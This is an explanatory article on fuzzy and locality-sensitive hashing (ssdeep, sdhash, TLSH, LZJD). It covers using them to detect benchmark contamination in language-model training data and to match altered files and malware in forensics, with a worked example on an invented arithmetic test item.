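# Fuzzy and locality-sensitive hashing for finding test items in AI training data

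## What counts as a near-duplicate of a test item?

Fuzzy hashing and locality-sensitive hashing are methods for finding data that are nearly, but not exactly, the same. Both turn a file or text into short codes. A fuzzy hash gives similar files similar codes, while a locality-sensitive hash makes similar inputs more likely than dissimilar ones to receive the same code. Digital forensics investigators use fuzzy hashes to recognise altered versions of known files, including malware. Search engine operators, and more recently builders of large language models, use locality-sensitive hashes to remove near-duplicate web pages. Model builders now also need to find out whether their test questions appear in a model's training text. Both kinds of hash seem suited to this, and how well they work depends mostly on how much a question can change and still count as the same question.

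### Tests and training text

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models, and a test item is one of those questions or tasks. Some benchmarks consist of school arithmetic, some of multiple-choice exams, some of programming jobs. An invented item of the arithmetic sort:

> A baker makes 12 loaves each morning and sells 9 of them by noon. How many are left?

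The test item has 18 words and 84 bytes (each character is one byte here, including spaces and punctuation), and its answer is 3. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right.

A training corpus is the body of text and code that a model learns from. Builders measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and Reflection trained the model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on 23.8 trillion. Nobody can read that much, and most benchmarks are public. According to the K2 Team, a test item can enter the corpus when a web page quotes it, when somebody generates synthetic training data from benchmark problems, or when a public dataset turns out to include the test questions. Contamination is the presence of test items, or versions of them, in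 the training corpus.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates why this matters with two imaginary students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having access to the answer key beforehand. Only knowledge of how each student prepared would distinguish them. Outsiders lack that knowledge for most AI models because the companies do not publish the training text.

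OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, partly because of contamination. The benchmark consists of 500 real software problems from open-source Python projects; a model must write a fix, and hidden tests check it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes probing GPT-5.2 and one model each from Anthropic and Google. For certain tasks, each model could reproduce the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from the project's release history. The other reason for giving up the benchmark was that OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 hard problems it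 audited.

A model that has seen a test item may score too high, but this does not always happen. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) adopts Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorising an item, where the model stores it, and exploiting it, where the stored item changes the model's answer. A model can memorise an item without exploiting it. Finding a test item in a corpus is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but is little help by itself in deciding how many points to take off.

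### Deduplication and decontamination

Builders clean a training corpus with both deduplication and decontamination. Deduplication compares the corpus with itself and keeps one copy of each repeated document, while decontamination compares it with an outside list of test items and should remove all matching material.

Because of this difference, deduplication can leave a test item in the training data. Suppose forty web pages quote the baker item. If the pages are copies of one another, perfect deduplication still leaves one of them, and the model trains on the item. If they are different blog posts that quote the item, deduplication leaves all forty, because the posts as a whole are not alike.

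The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes different comparisons for deduplication and decontamination. To deduplicate, Reflection's team first removed exact copies, then used hashes to find pairs of documents that looked alike, then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If a pair was close enough, they dropped the document they ranked lower. To decontaminate, they measured how much of a test item occurs inside a training document, regardless of the document's length. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls these two kinds of comparison resemblance and containment. Resemblance is how much two objects of similar size have in common, and containment is whether a large object includes a small one.

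Test items are also far rarer than ordinary duplicates. The first deduplication pass for *Olmo 3* (2025), a language model with public training data, removed 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. In the dataset where the K2 Team found the most contamination, it affected 0.026% of documents. The team reports removing 88,625 documents, and 84.6% of the matches behind that figure came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and its successor MMLU-Pro.

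### Exact codes and approximate ones

The cheapest way to find copies is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a code of 256 bits, and two identical inputs always give the same code. Now change one word of the baker item:

> A baker makes 12 loaves each day and sells 9 of them by noon. How many are left?

Changing even one byte of a text changes about half the bits of its 256-bit cryptographic hash, as many as would differ for an unrelated sentence. Cryptographers want this because it stops a forger from working towards a given hash in small steps. But it makes the hash useless for finding near copies, since comparing two hashes shows only whether the texts match exactly.

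Similarity-preserving hashing measures how alike two objects are. In the scheme described by Breitinger and colleagues, one function extracts features from each object and packs them into a short digest. A second function compares two digests and returns a score, which they recommend should be between 0 and 1. Two features either match or don't, and the score rises with the number of matches. The score therefore depends on which features are used. The strings "ababa" and "cdcdc" are similar if the feature is an alternating pattern, but have nothing in common if the features are individual letters.

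The usual feature for text is the n-gram, or shingle, which is a run of *n* consecutive words, tokens or characters. The first three word 3-grams of the baker item are "A baker makes", "baker makes 12" and "makes 12 loaves". A text of *m* words has *m* − *n* + 1 word n-grams, so this 18-word item has 16 3-grams.

With texts reduced to sets of n-grams, both kinds of comparison become simple fractions. Jaccard similarity, which measures resemblance, is the number of n-grams that two sets share divided by the number in their union:

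$J(A,B) = |A \cap B| \, / \, |A \cup B|$

Containment is the share of one set's n-grams that also occur in the other:

$C(A,B) = |A \cap B| \, / \, |A|$

The choice between containment and Jaccard similarity matters a good deal for short items. If a web page has 2,000 distinct 3-grams, including all 16 from the baker item, the containment of the item in the page is 1, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.008.

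In practice, a near-duplicate is any text that scores above a chosen threshold. For *GLAN-QnA-KR* (2026), a corpus of Korean questions and answers, the threshold was a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 on runs of three characters. Reflection's team removed a training document if it contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs of any test item. Both thresholds are judgments about how much shared text is too much, and a document that shares no strings with a test item will not be flagged under any threshold.

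In 2014, Breitinger and colleagues, writing about forensic files, sorted matching methods by the level at which they compare data. Bytewise matching, which they equate with "fuzzy hashing", looks only at raw bytes. Syntactic matching uses the structure of a format, somewhat as a program does when it splits text into words before hashing. Semantic matching is meant to follow human categories. They warn that bytewise methods assume that "artifacts that humans perceive as similar have similar byte-level encodings", and that this assumption does not always hold.

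### Degrees of sameness

With test items it fails easily. Here is the baker again:

> Every day a bakery produces a dozen loaves, 9 of which are gone by midday. What remains?

Anyone who can solve the first problem can solve this one, and the answer is still 3, but almost none of the original wording remains. There are several degrees of similarity between an exact copy and a problem that only has the same solution.

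| Degree | What changes | What the two texts still share |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Nothing | Every byte |
| Reformatted copy | Capitals, spacing, punctuation, markup, layout of answer options | The words, mostly in order; runs of bytes wherever the formatting is the same |
| Light edit | A word or two ("morning" to "day") | Long runs of bytes on either side of the edit |
| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure | Meaning, with a few stray words and numerals |
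| Translation | The language | Meaning, numerals, some proper names |
| Same problem in a different story | Characters, objects, often the numbers | The method of solution |

For hashing, the important distinction is between light edits and paraphrases. A lightly edited copy still has long strings in common with the test item. A reformatted copy may not, since putting a sentence in capitals changes the byte of nearly every letter, but a program can undo that by lower-casing all the text first. This kind of cleanup doesn't help with a paraphrase, which shares the test item's meaning but almost none of its wording beyond short strings such as the numeral 9.

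The K2 Team states that its search will not find a test item that has been paraphrased or translated. The *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) team translated its training corpus into 36 languages but screened the English source documents first, because a search for matching text can miss translated test items. In the audit of *GLAN-QnA-KR*, which checked for test questions from seven benchmarks, the highest Jaccard score was 0.163, far below the 0.8 threshold. A separate check compared embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. It found one borderline item, with a similarity of 0.901, that the Jaccard search had not flagged.

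How much the lower rows of the table matter depends on how many duplicates fall in them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists what exact deduplication can leave behind, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic variants, but gives no counts. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) counted semantic duplicates, which are training texts that pose the same problem as a test item, or one that subsumes it, in different words or code. They searched training data from Olmo 3 by meaning, then had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by form. The test items came from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises.

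The largest group in both sets was the same algorithm under a different problem statement (the last row of the table), with 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs. Paraphrases in the same language made up 9.9% and 19.3%, near-verbatim restatements 15.3% and 2.2%, and translations between human languages under 2% of each. Translation between programming languages hardly occurred for CodeForces but accounted for 7.9% of the MBPP pairs. In most of the remaining pairs, the training problem was more general than the test item. For example, the corpus had the hard version of a puzzle about cutting up a polygon, and the benchmark had the easy version. These percentages cover only the pairs that one search found, so any form the search tends to miss will look rarer than it is.

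Whether the last row counts as contamination is open to dispute. Angulo and colleagues decide such cases by asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. It would have for verbatim, reformatted, paraphrased and translated items, so they class all of these as direct contamination. If the corpus holds only the source document from which somebody wrote the item, secrecy would not have helped, so they class that case as a separate type. They put the "soft contamination" of Spiesberger and colleagues in another type, in which the pattern leaks rather than any particular item. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

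The functional definition makes sense for a hard contest problem, where finding one trick may be most of the work. For easy items it is very broad, and nearly every school workbook with a page on subtraction contains a duplicate of the baker item. Spiesberger and colleagues themselves found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate. Any count of contamination should therefore report different-story cases separately from paraphrases.

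Two items can also share a string of words without being near-duplicates. *Tev* (2026), a set of practice environments for AI agents, calibrated its overlap check by running it on different tasks from the same benchmark. Some of these tasks shared a run of 13 words only because they ended with the same instruction.

### Precision and recall

A search for duplicates can be judged by its precision, the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, and its recall, the share of duplicates that it flags. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a language model to recognise duplicates of CodeForces problems and tested it on 512 pairs, of which 128 were duplicates. The model flagged 107 of the duplicates and 3 pairs that were not duplicates, so its precision was 107/110, or 97%, and its recall was 107/128, or 84%.

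Precision depends on how rare duplicates are. A quarter of those 512 pairs were duplicates, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues put the natural rate at about 4 items in 10,000. If the classifier made errors at the same rates on 10,000 items of ordinary training data, it would catch three of the four duplicates and raise about 78 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 4%. A corpus builder may still accept that, because a false alarm removes one document out of billions, while a miss leaves a test item in the corpus.

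A search's recall depends on which rows of the table count as near-duplicates. Of the 197,149 matches that the K2 Team removed, about 172,000 were near-exact copies, the kind that a search for shared strings should find. Suppose such a search found every copy and light edit but missed every paraphrase, and paraphrases made up half of the contaminating texts. Its recall would be 100% if only copies and light edits counted as near-duplicates, and 50% if paraphrases counted too.

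## How does context-triggered piecewise hashing recognise almost identical files?

One of the most common fuzzy hashes began as a spam filter. Spam tends to arrive in many slightly different versions, so a list of exact hashes misses most of it. Tridgell (2002) therefore wrote spamsum, a program that gives similar emails similar checksums. It uses a technique from rsync, Tridgell's earlier tool for finding which parts of a file have changed since the last backup.

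*Identifying almost identical files using context triggered piecewise hashing* (Kornblum, 2006) adapted spamsum for forensics. Investigators already compared cryptographic hashes of the files on a suspect's drive with lists of known files' hashes, but changing one bit of a known file was enough to prevent a match. Kornblum's program, ssdeep, can still connect the altered file to the original. It uses context-triggered piecewise hashing (CTPH), which cuts a file at points triggered by its content and then hashes each piece.

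Although ssdeep is old, it is still in use. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026), a study of private blocklists for malware, counts it among the three most common hashes of its kind, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal uses it. The ssdeep project acknowledges that "better fuzzy hashes" exist, and says the program survives because it is fast and a de facto standard. ssdeep works on any bytes, including text. For instance, *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) used it to group near-duplicate YARA rules, short text files that describe patterns found in malware.

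### Why fixed blocks fail

The obvious way to hash a file in pieces is to cut it into blocks of equal length. A forensic copying tool called dcfldd does this with blocks of 512 bytes, so that a copying error spoils only one hash out of many. Twelve-byte blocks happen to divide the 84 bytes of the baker item evenly:

```
A baker make|s 12 loaves |each morning| and sells 9| of them by |noon. How ma|ny are left?
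```

If somebody changes a letter, six of the seven blocks still match. But suppose a web page quotes the item and puts a quotation mark in front of it:

```
"A baker mak|es 12 loaves| each mornin|g and sells |9 of them by| noon. How m|any are left|?
```

Now none of the blocks match, although the two texts differ by one byte. Baier and Breitinger, in *Security Aspects of Piecewise Hashing in Computer Forensics*, point out that inserting or deleting a byte in the first block is enough to stop dcfldd from recognising a known file. The blocks sit at fixed distances from the start of the file, so either change shifts all the later text relative to the block boundaries. CTPH avoids this by using the text itself to set the boundaries.

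### How ssdeep computes a signature

The program slides a window of seven bytes along the file and computes a number, the rolling hash, at every position. In the current code, which Tridgell, Grohne and OI (2017) released as *ssdeep*, this number has three parts:

$r = h_1 + h_2 + h_3$

$h_1$ is the sum of the bytes in the window. $h_2$ is a weighted sum in which the newest byte counts seven times and the oldest once. $h_3$ is a 32-bit number that the program shifts five places to the left at each step and combines with the new byte by exclusive-or. After seven steps, a byte no longer affects any of the three parts, so *r* depends only on the seven bytes in the window. $h_3$ makes *r* large enough for big files.

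The program makes a cut after the current byte if

$r \equiv -1 \pmod{b}$

where *b* is the block size. In other words, it cuts wherever dividing *r* by *b* leaves a remainder of *b* − 1. If *r* behaves like a random number, this happens at one position in *b*, and the pieces average *b* bytes in length.

The baker item has a block size of 3. After its first two bytes, "A" (65) and a space (32), $h_1$ is 97, $h_2$ is 7 × 32 + 6 × 65 = 614, and $h_3$ is 2,048. The total is 2,759, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the program cuts there. Carrying on in the same way to the end gives 33 pieces:

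```
A |baker| |m|a|kes 12| |lo|a|v|es e|ach| morni|ng| an|d |s|e|lls 9 of th|e|m |by no|on.| |H|ow| |m|an|y are| |lef|t?
```

The method only requires that the same seven bytes always produce the same decision about whether to cut, wherever they appear in a file. The cuts do not depend on words or grammar.

The program next hashes each piece with FNV (Fowler–Noll–Vo), a fast, non-cryptographic hash. It keeps only the last six bits of the result, which have 64 possible values, and writes them as one character of base64, an alphabet of letters, digits and two symbols. The piece "A " becomes M and "baker" becomes S. Different pieces sometimes get the same character because there are only 64, and here "a" and "lo" both become E.

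The block size, *b*, depends on the length of the file, but the program picks it from a fixed series (3, 6, 12, 24 and so on), as MetaCPAN's *Digest::ssdeep* explains. Kornblum wanted at most 64 pieces, but if *b* were the length divided by 64, adding a few bytes to a file would change *b*, and with it all the cuts. For a file of *n* bytes, the current code starts with the smallest *b* in the series for which 64*b* is at least *n*. If this yields fewer than 32 characters, it halves *b*. If there are too many cuts, it puts everything left over into the last piece, so in some files the final character stands for a long stretch of data.

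Two versions of a file can still fall on different sides of a step in the series. For this reason ssdeep computes two signatures, a fine one with block size *b* and a coarse one with block size 2*b*. The full result for the baker item is:

```
3:MSFIEPFEETuVW20zWAWA45eFtJFIiKFs8:M2IEPFEETuVg6AY4FtLQFs8
```

The 3 is the block size, the next 33 characters are the fine signature and the last 23 are the coarse one. An average 84-byte text would have about 28 and 14 characters, so this item has more cuts than usual. A shorter example to work through is "Hello, World!" followed by a line break, for which Docs.rs' *ffuzzy*, a reimplementation of ssdeep, gives the signature 3:aaX8v:aV.

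### What a small change does to the signature

A quotation mark added in front of the baker item can affect a cut only while it is inside the seven-byte window, and it has left the window by the "r" of "baker". From there on, every cut falls at the same place in the text as before. The first two pieces become four, so the opening MS of the fine signature becomes sHEP, and the other 31 characters stay the same.

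Changing the 9 to an 8 makes a different problem, with 4 as its answer, but changes only two characters of the signature, from WA to 6B. The cut after "th" disappears and a new one appears after "8 ", so the pieces "lls 9 of th" and "e" become "lls 8 " and "of the".

Kornblum says that one changed byte can alter at most two characters, which describes large files well. With a block size of 768, each of the seven windows containing the changed byte has a 1 in 768 chance of triggering a cut, both before and after the change. The chance that any cut moves is therefore below 2%. The byte almost always changes only one piece, and so at most one character. In one case out of 64, that character stays the same because its six bits happen to match.

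At a block size of 3, however, seven windows contain two or three cuts on average, so a single byte can change several pieces, and the limit of two is only a rule of thumb here. The rest of the signature still stays the same, because the changed byte stops affecting the cuts once the window has moved past it.

### From two signatures to a score

To compare two files, ssdeep needs only their signatures. It counts the edits that turn one string into the other and rescales the count so that 100 is a perfect match:

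$M = 100\left(1 - \frac{e}{l_1 + l_2}\right)$

Here $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the lengths of the two strings and *e* is the weighted number of edits. In the current code, inserting or deleting a character adds 1 to *e* and changing one adds 2.

Wallace (2015), in *Optimizing ssDeep for use at scale*, prints two signatures whose fine parts have 57 and 58 characters. Their first characters differ, which adds 2 to the edit distance *e*, and at the end one has "y" where the other has "V6", which adds 3. With *e* = 5, the formula gives 95.7. The program reports 97 because it rounds to whole numbers during the calculation.

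Kornblum's demonstration used heavier edits. He saved the 272 words of the Gettysburg Address as a Word document, then changed the font, added two paragraphs at the start, and inserted extra words throughout the text ("Four score and like seven years ago"). He also reversed the meaning of several clauses and pasted "I AM THE LIZARD KING!" a few dozen times at the end. The original and edited versions scored 57. Some of the match may come from the file format, because a Word file contains a good deal besides the text.

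The program ssdeep can also match a large part of a file to the whole. Kornblum took the first 120,000 and the last 113,478 bytes of a 313,478-byte photograph, and they scored 54 and 65 respectively against the whole. In an example from Forensics Wiki's *Ssdeep*, the first 29% of a video file scores 57 against the complete video. These are single cases, so they don't give an error rate.

### Limits built into the comparison

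A fragment that is too small cannot be matched to the original file, because two signatures are comparable only if they share a block size. A file with block sizes 768 and 1,536 can be compared only with files that have the same pair, 384 and 768, or 1,536 and 3,072. Its score against any other file is 0, whatever the contents. Kornblum puts the smallest usable fragment at about a third of the original. Jakobs, Lambertz and Hilgert (2022) say in *ssdeeper* that two files are most likely not comparable if one is more than about 4 times as long as the other.

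The code also requires the two signatures to share a run of seven characters. If they don't, the program gives a score of 0 without counting the edits. According to a comment in Tridgell's original code, this greatly reduces false matches at low scores and has hardly any effect on catching spam. The rule can also reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing 1,000 signatures with one another takes 499,500 comparisons, but Wallace avoids most of them by storing every seven-character run in a database index and retrieving only signatures that share a run with the one being checked. However, Jakobs and colleagues note that someone can prevent a match by altering every seventh piece of a file.

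The last limit concerns short files. Below a block size of 48, the score cannot exceed

$\frac{b}{3} \times \min(l_1, l_2)$

so a fine signature at block size 3 can earn one point for each character of the shorter string. Short signatures can agree by accident, and the cap keeps such accidents from looking like strong evidence.

The SourceForge bug report *Small Identical text files fail to match with the -d* (2012) shows the effect of the cap. A user complained that two identical text files scored only 46, which is the number of characters in their fine signature. Kornblum closed the report as invalid and answered that the algorithm needs about 4 KB of input. The current code gives identical signatures a score of 100 without applying the cap, but it still applies the cap if the signatures differ at all.

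Somebody who worked only from Kornblum's paper would not know about all of this. Jakobs and colleagues compared the paper with version 2.14.1 of the program and found several differences:

| Point | Paper | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Starting block size | Rounds down to a step in the series | Rounds up |
| Cost of changing a character | 3 | 2 |
| Cost of swapping two characters | 5 | No separate rule; works out at 4 |
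| Common run of seven characters | Not mentioned | Required |
| Cap on scores at small block sizes | Not mentioned | Applies below block size 48 |
| Files with both block sizes in common | No rule for combining two scores | Takes the higher score |

Most of the unmentioned rules were already in Tridgell's 2002 code, which rounds up, requires the common run, caps the score and takes the higher of two results. Jakobs and colleagues regard several of the differences as reasonable design choices, but object to taking the higher score. The coarse signature is shorter and therefore less accurate, so they expect this rule to produce more false matches.

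### The baker item under ssdeep

For an average text of 84 bytes, the cap comes to about 28 points out of 100. The fine signature has roughly 28 characters worth one point each, and the coarse signature has 14 worth two points each. Because the baker item has more cuts than average, it does somewhat better: 33 points from the fine signature and 46 from the coarse one. Under the rules of the current code, small changes to the item have these effects:

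| Version compared with the item | Change in the fine signature | Score without the cap | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | None | 100 | 100 |
| Line break added at the end | 1 character | 99 | 46 |
| Quotation mark added at the start | 2 characters become 4 | 97 | 46 |
| "9" changed to "8" | 2 characters | 96 | 46 |
| "morning" changed to "day" | 6 characters become 3 | 90 | 44 |

An invisible line break lowers the score by 54 points, and changing a whole word lowers it by 56. The score can therefore separate an exact copy from everything else, but it is a poor measure of how much of a short text has changed. Whether 46 counts as a match depends on the threshold. Kornblum's ssdeep reports any score above 0, so it would flag all five versions. Tridgell's spamsum has a default threshold of 90, which only the exact copy would reach.

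Some edits lose the match altogether because of the rule about seven common characters. Seven pieces at block size 3 take up about 21 bytes on average, and the cut that opens the first piece depends on up to seven bytes before it. An edited copy therefore needs an unbroken stretch of about 21 to 28 bytes that it shares with the original, though less is enough where the cuts lie close together, as in the 18 bytes of "m by noon. How man". The rewritten version of the item, about a bakery that produces a dozen loaves, shares no string with the original longer than " loaves" (seven bytes including the space), so it would score 0 unless seven signature characters matched by coincidence.

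For a search of web pages, the limit on length is a worse problem than any of these. Suppose a page of 50,000 bytes quotes the baker item word for word. The formula in Kornblum's paper gives the page a block size of 768. The current code starts at 1,536, which should give about 33 pieces, and falls back to 768 if there are fewer than 32. Either way, the page shares no block size with the item, whose signatures are at 3 and 6, so the score is 0. It would still be 0 if the page consisted entirely of copies of the item.

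To find the quotation with ssdeep, a corpus builder would first have to cut the page into short passages. A passage of up to 384 bytes, or about 70 words, has a block size of 3 or 6, so ssdeep can compare it with the item. If the passage contains the item and any other text, it can score at most 46.

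## How well do similarity digests work on binaries, and what defeats them?

The block sizes that stop ssdeep from matching a short text to a long page also limit its use on programs. A binary, or file of machine code, may contain a much smaller library or share scattered parts with another version of the same program. The digests sdhash, TLSH and LZJD don't use block sizes. Each records different information about a file, so they differ in which files they rate as similar.

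### What the digests keep of a file

sdhash keeps a file's rarest parts. As its author Roussev (2011) explains in *An Evaluation of Forensic Similarity Hashes*, the program looks at runs of 64 bytes and picks from each neighbourhood the run least likely to occur by chance. Nobody can tabulate the probability of every 64-byte string, so sdhash estimates it from the run's entropy, a measure of how varied the bytes are. It ignores runs with very little variety, such as long stretches of zeros, because many unrelated files contain them.

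The program stores the selected runs in Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that starts out as all zeros, and adding an item sets a few of the bits, at positions that depend on the item's hash. In sdhash each filter has 2,048 bits and holds 128 runs, enough for 7 or 8 KB of the file. Larger files need more filters, so the digest grows to 2–3% of the file's size. If digest *F* has *n* filters and *G* has at least as many, their similarity is

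$S(F,G) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} D(f_i, g_j)$

where *D* estimates, from the bits that two filters share, what fraction of their runs they have in common beyond chance. The formula pairs each filter of the smaller digest with its best match anywhere in the larger one, which lets a small file match part of a big one.

Changing one byte changes every 64-byte run that includes it. This hardly matters in a large file, but the 84-byte baker item has only 21 such runs, and all of them include its middle 44 bytes. If any of those bytes changes, the original and edited versions have no runs in common.

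TLSH, the Trend Micro Locality Sensitive Hash, roughly summarizes how often short byte patterns occur in a file. It slides a five-byte window along the file and at each position takes six of the ten triples of bytes in the window. The bytes in a triple need not be adjacent, so the window "baker" contains "bkr" as well as "ake". The program hashes each triple to choose a bucket and adds one to that bucket's count. For each of 128 buckets, ranked from emptiest to fullest, the digest records only the quartile, which takes two bits. A short header holds a checksum and the file's approximate length.

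Comparing two TLSH digests gives a distance instead of a similarity score. The distance is 0 for identical files and rises as more buckets fall into different quartiles, with no upper limit. The TLSH website gives a minimum input of 50 bytes, and the project's code has a conservative mode that requires 256. The baker item meets the first minimum but not the second. Its 80 windows supply only 480 triples, so a few changed words can move many buckets into another quartile.

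LZJD, the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, borrows its features from file compression. Raff and Nicholas (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash*, describe a program that cuts a file into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that is not yet on its list. The baker item begins:

```
A| |b|a|k|e|r| m|ak|es| 1|2| l|o|av|es |ea|c|h| mo|rn
```

The "a" in "baker" is new, so LZJD stores it as a phrase. When LZJD reaches the "a" in "makes", that phrase is already on the list, so it adds the next letter and stores "ak". Phrases get longer as the file goes on. LZJD then estimates the Jaccard similarity of two files' sets of phrases with MinHash, which keeps only the 1,024 smallest hash values from each set. This gives an error of about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 3%, and a digest of at most about 4 KB.

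The digests also differ in how they handle reordering, which is common in binaries because the same functions can appear in any order. ssdeep compares its signatures as strings, in order, so a moved block lowers the score. TLSH's histogram doesn't record positions, so moving a block affects only the few windows that straddle its edges. sdhash tolerates reordering if the moved pieces are much longer than 64 bytes. LZJD also compares unordered sets, but how it splits a passage into phrases depends on everything before it, so a moved passage may yield somewhat different phrases.

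### Finding documents and fragments

Roussev first tested ssdeep and sdhash on files of random bytes that shared only what the experiment put in them. Each setting had 1,000 trials, and a tool passed if it gave a score above zero in at least 95% of them. In the test of recognising a 64 KB object inside a larger file, ssdeep passed for files of up to 192 KB and sdhash for files of up to 64 MB, the largest size tested.

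ssdeep did worse when the shared material was in pieces. In one test, two 256 KB files had half their content in common, scattered at random. ssdeep noticed the similarity in 35% of trials when there were four pieces and in 4% when there were eight, while sdhash noticed it every time.

The second test used 4,457 real files from US government websites. Roussev examined 1,699 pairs that at least one tool had flagged, without knowing which, and judged whether the files really had something in common:

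| | True pairs | False pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ssdeep | 653 | 310 | 68% | 55% |
| sdhash | 1,124 | 71 | 94% | 95% |

The recall figures are relative to the 1,189 true pairs that either tool found, since nobody could check all ten million possible pairs. The comparison also somewhat favours sdhash, because Roussev chose sdhash's score thresholds by looking at the same files and gave ssdeep no threshold. Spreadsheets with a lot of empty space account for 199 of ssdeep's false pairs, and without them its precision would be 85%. The difference in recall is too large for these factors to explain. However, the collection contained no programs, and most of the true pairs were web pages, which usually matched because they had the same template.

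Raff and Nicholas cut a random piece out of each file in the same collection and checked whether the original file got the highest score. When the piece was 1% of the file, LZJD ranked the right file first in 98.5% of cases, sdhash in 57.9% and ssdeep in none. But LZJD's average score for a correct match was only 1.3 out of 100. Such a low score is enough for ranking when the original is certain to be in the collection, but someone searching a training corpus doesn't know whether a test item is there and has to decide what score counts as a match. A threshold near 1 would be of little use, because even files of random bytes share some short phrases.

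*Combining AI and AM* (Uhlig, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) tested the harder question of whether a file contains a given fragment. On JavaScript files, ssdeep and TLSH were right only 50% of the time. A neural network given the digests as input reached 93%, but it had to be trained on files containing that fragment, which would be awkward with thousands of test items.

### Sorting malware into families

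Analysts use digests on binaries mostly to group malware into families of programs that derive from the same source code. *If at first you don't succeed, trie, trie again* (Gonzalez, 2025) reports that TLSH is a common choice for this, but that technical limitations have kept analysts from applying it to larger datasets.

Raff and Nicholas assigned each malware sample to the family of its most similar neighbour. The Windows samples came from nine families and the Android samples from twenty. These are the accuracies, with every family given equal weight:

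| Files | ssdeep | sdhash | LZJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware, raw bytes | 38.4% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| Windows malware, as disassembled code | 26.6% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| Android malware, in its compressed package | 13.6% | 5.8% | 81.3% |
| Android malware, unpacked | 24.2% | 8.3% | 87.5% |

On the Android files, sdhash did barely better than guessing, which would get 5%. It had selected features that nearly all Android apps share, so nearest neighbours scored above 99 on average, whatever their family.

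Finding a nearest neighbour, the task on which LZJD scored 98%, is relatively easy because a sample needs only one close relative among thousands of files. *Family Ties* (Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, which clustered 79,993 Windows malware samples and compared the clusters with the known families. ssdeep had a precision of 96.7% and a recall of 17.2%, while TLSH had 95.9% and 17.4%. The clusters were mostly pure, but they split each family into many small parts. ssdeep left 34,866 samples with no partner.

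Vitale and colleagues found that the tools used to build the executable files, rather than the malicious code, probably explain up to 45% of the clusters that mixed families. These tools include installers and packers (programs that compress or encrypt other programs). One ssdeep cluster had 173 samples from 19 families, all produced by the same tool for turning scripts into executables. Test items that end with the same stock instruction cause the same kind of false match.

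In *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means*, Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues (2025) converted digests of malware from the first three months of 2024 into lists of numbers and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of groups by distance. TLSH and a hash of each program's list of imported libraries both gave fairly distinct groups. With ssdeep, only a few families, such as WannaCry, stood out. The evidence is weak because the study relies mainly on plots and gives no accuracy rates. The conversion to numbers may also explain ssdeep's result, because k-means treats characters with neighbouring values as similar, but each character in an ssdeep signature is part of a hash, so those characters are no more alike than any other two.

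### The same program, compiled again

A compiler translates source code into machine code for a particular type of processor. Most compilers offer several optimisation levels, which balance compiling time, program speed and file size differently. Compiling the same source code with another compiler or at another level gives a program that does the same job with different instructions.

Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti (2018), in *Beyond Precision and Recall*, tested digests on five small Linux utilities, each compiled at the GCC compiler's five optimisation levels. ssdeep could not reliably match the different versions of a utility. sdhash gave them average scores between 0 and 10, but a threshold of 4 excluded all false matches and still recognised some of the utilities. TLSH could match the optimised versions with one another if some false positives were allowed, but could not match them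 with the unoptimised version.

With five larger programs, sdhash gave every related pair a score above zero and every unrelated pair a score of zero. For every program except the encryption library OpenSSL, though, these matches depended on the data in the binaries rather than the instructions. Data such as error messages and tables can stay the same when the compiler settings change. When Pagani and colleagues compared only the machine code, the digests matched only OpenSSL, much of which is in hand-written assembly language that the compiler has to leave as it is.

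Compiler choice mattered less when the compilers were closely related. Both sdhash and TLSH matched 96% of the binaries between versions 5 and 6 of GCC. The exception was SQLite, a database program whose developers merge all of its source code into one file of 136,000 lines, which gives the compiler more freedom to rearrange the code.

A tiny edit to the source code can change bytes throughout a binary, because machine code refers to data and functions by their addresses. If an edit makes one part of the file longer, later parts may move, and the linker, which assembles the finished file, must then update every reference to them. Pagani and colleagues measured a similar effect when they built libraries into larger programs, where adjusting the addresses changed about 10% of a library's bytes. This is far too much for sdhash, whose scores usually drop below 10 once random changes affect 1%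 of a file.

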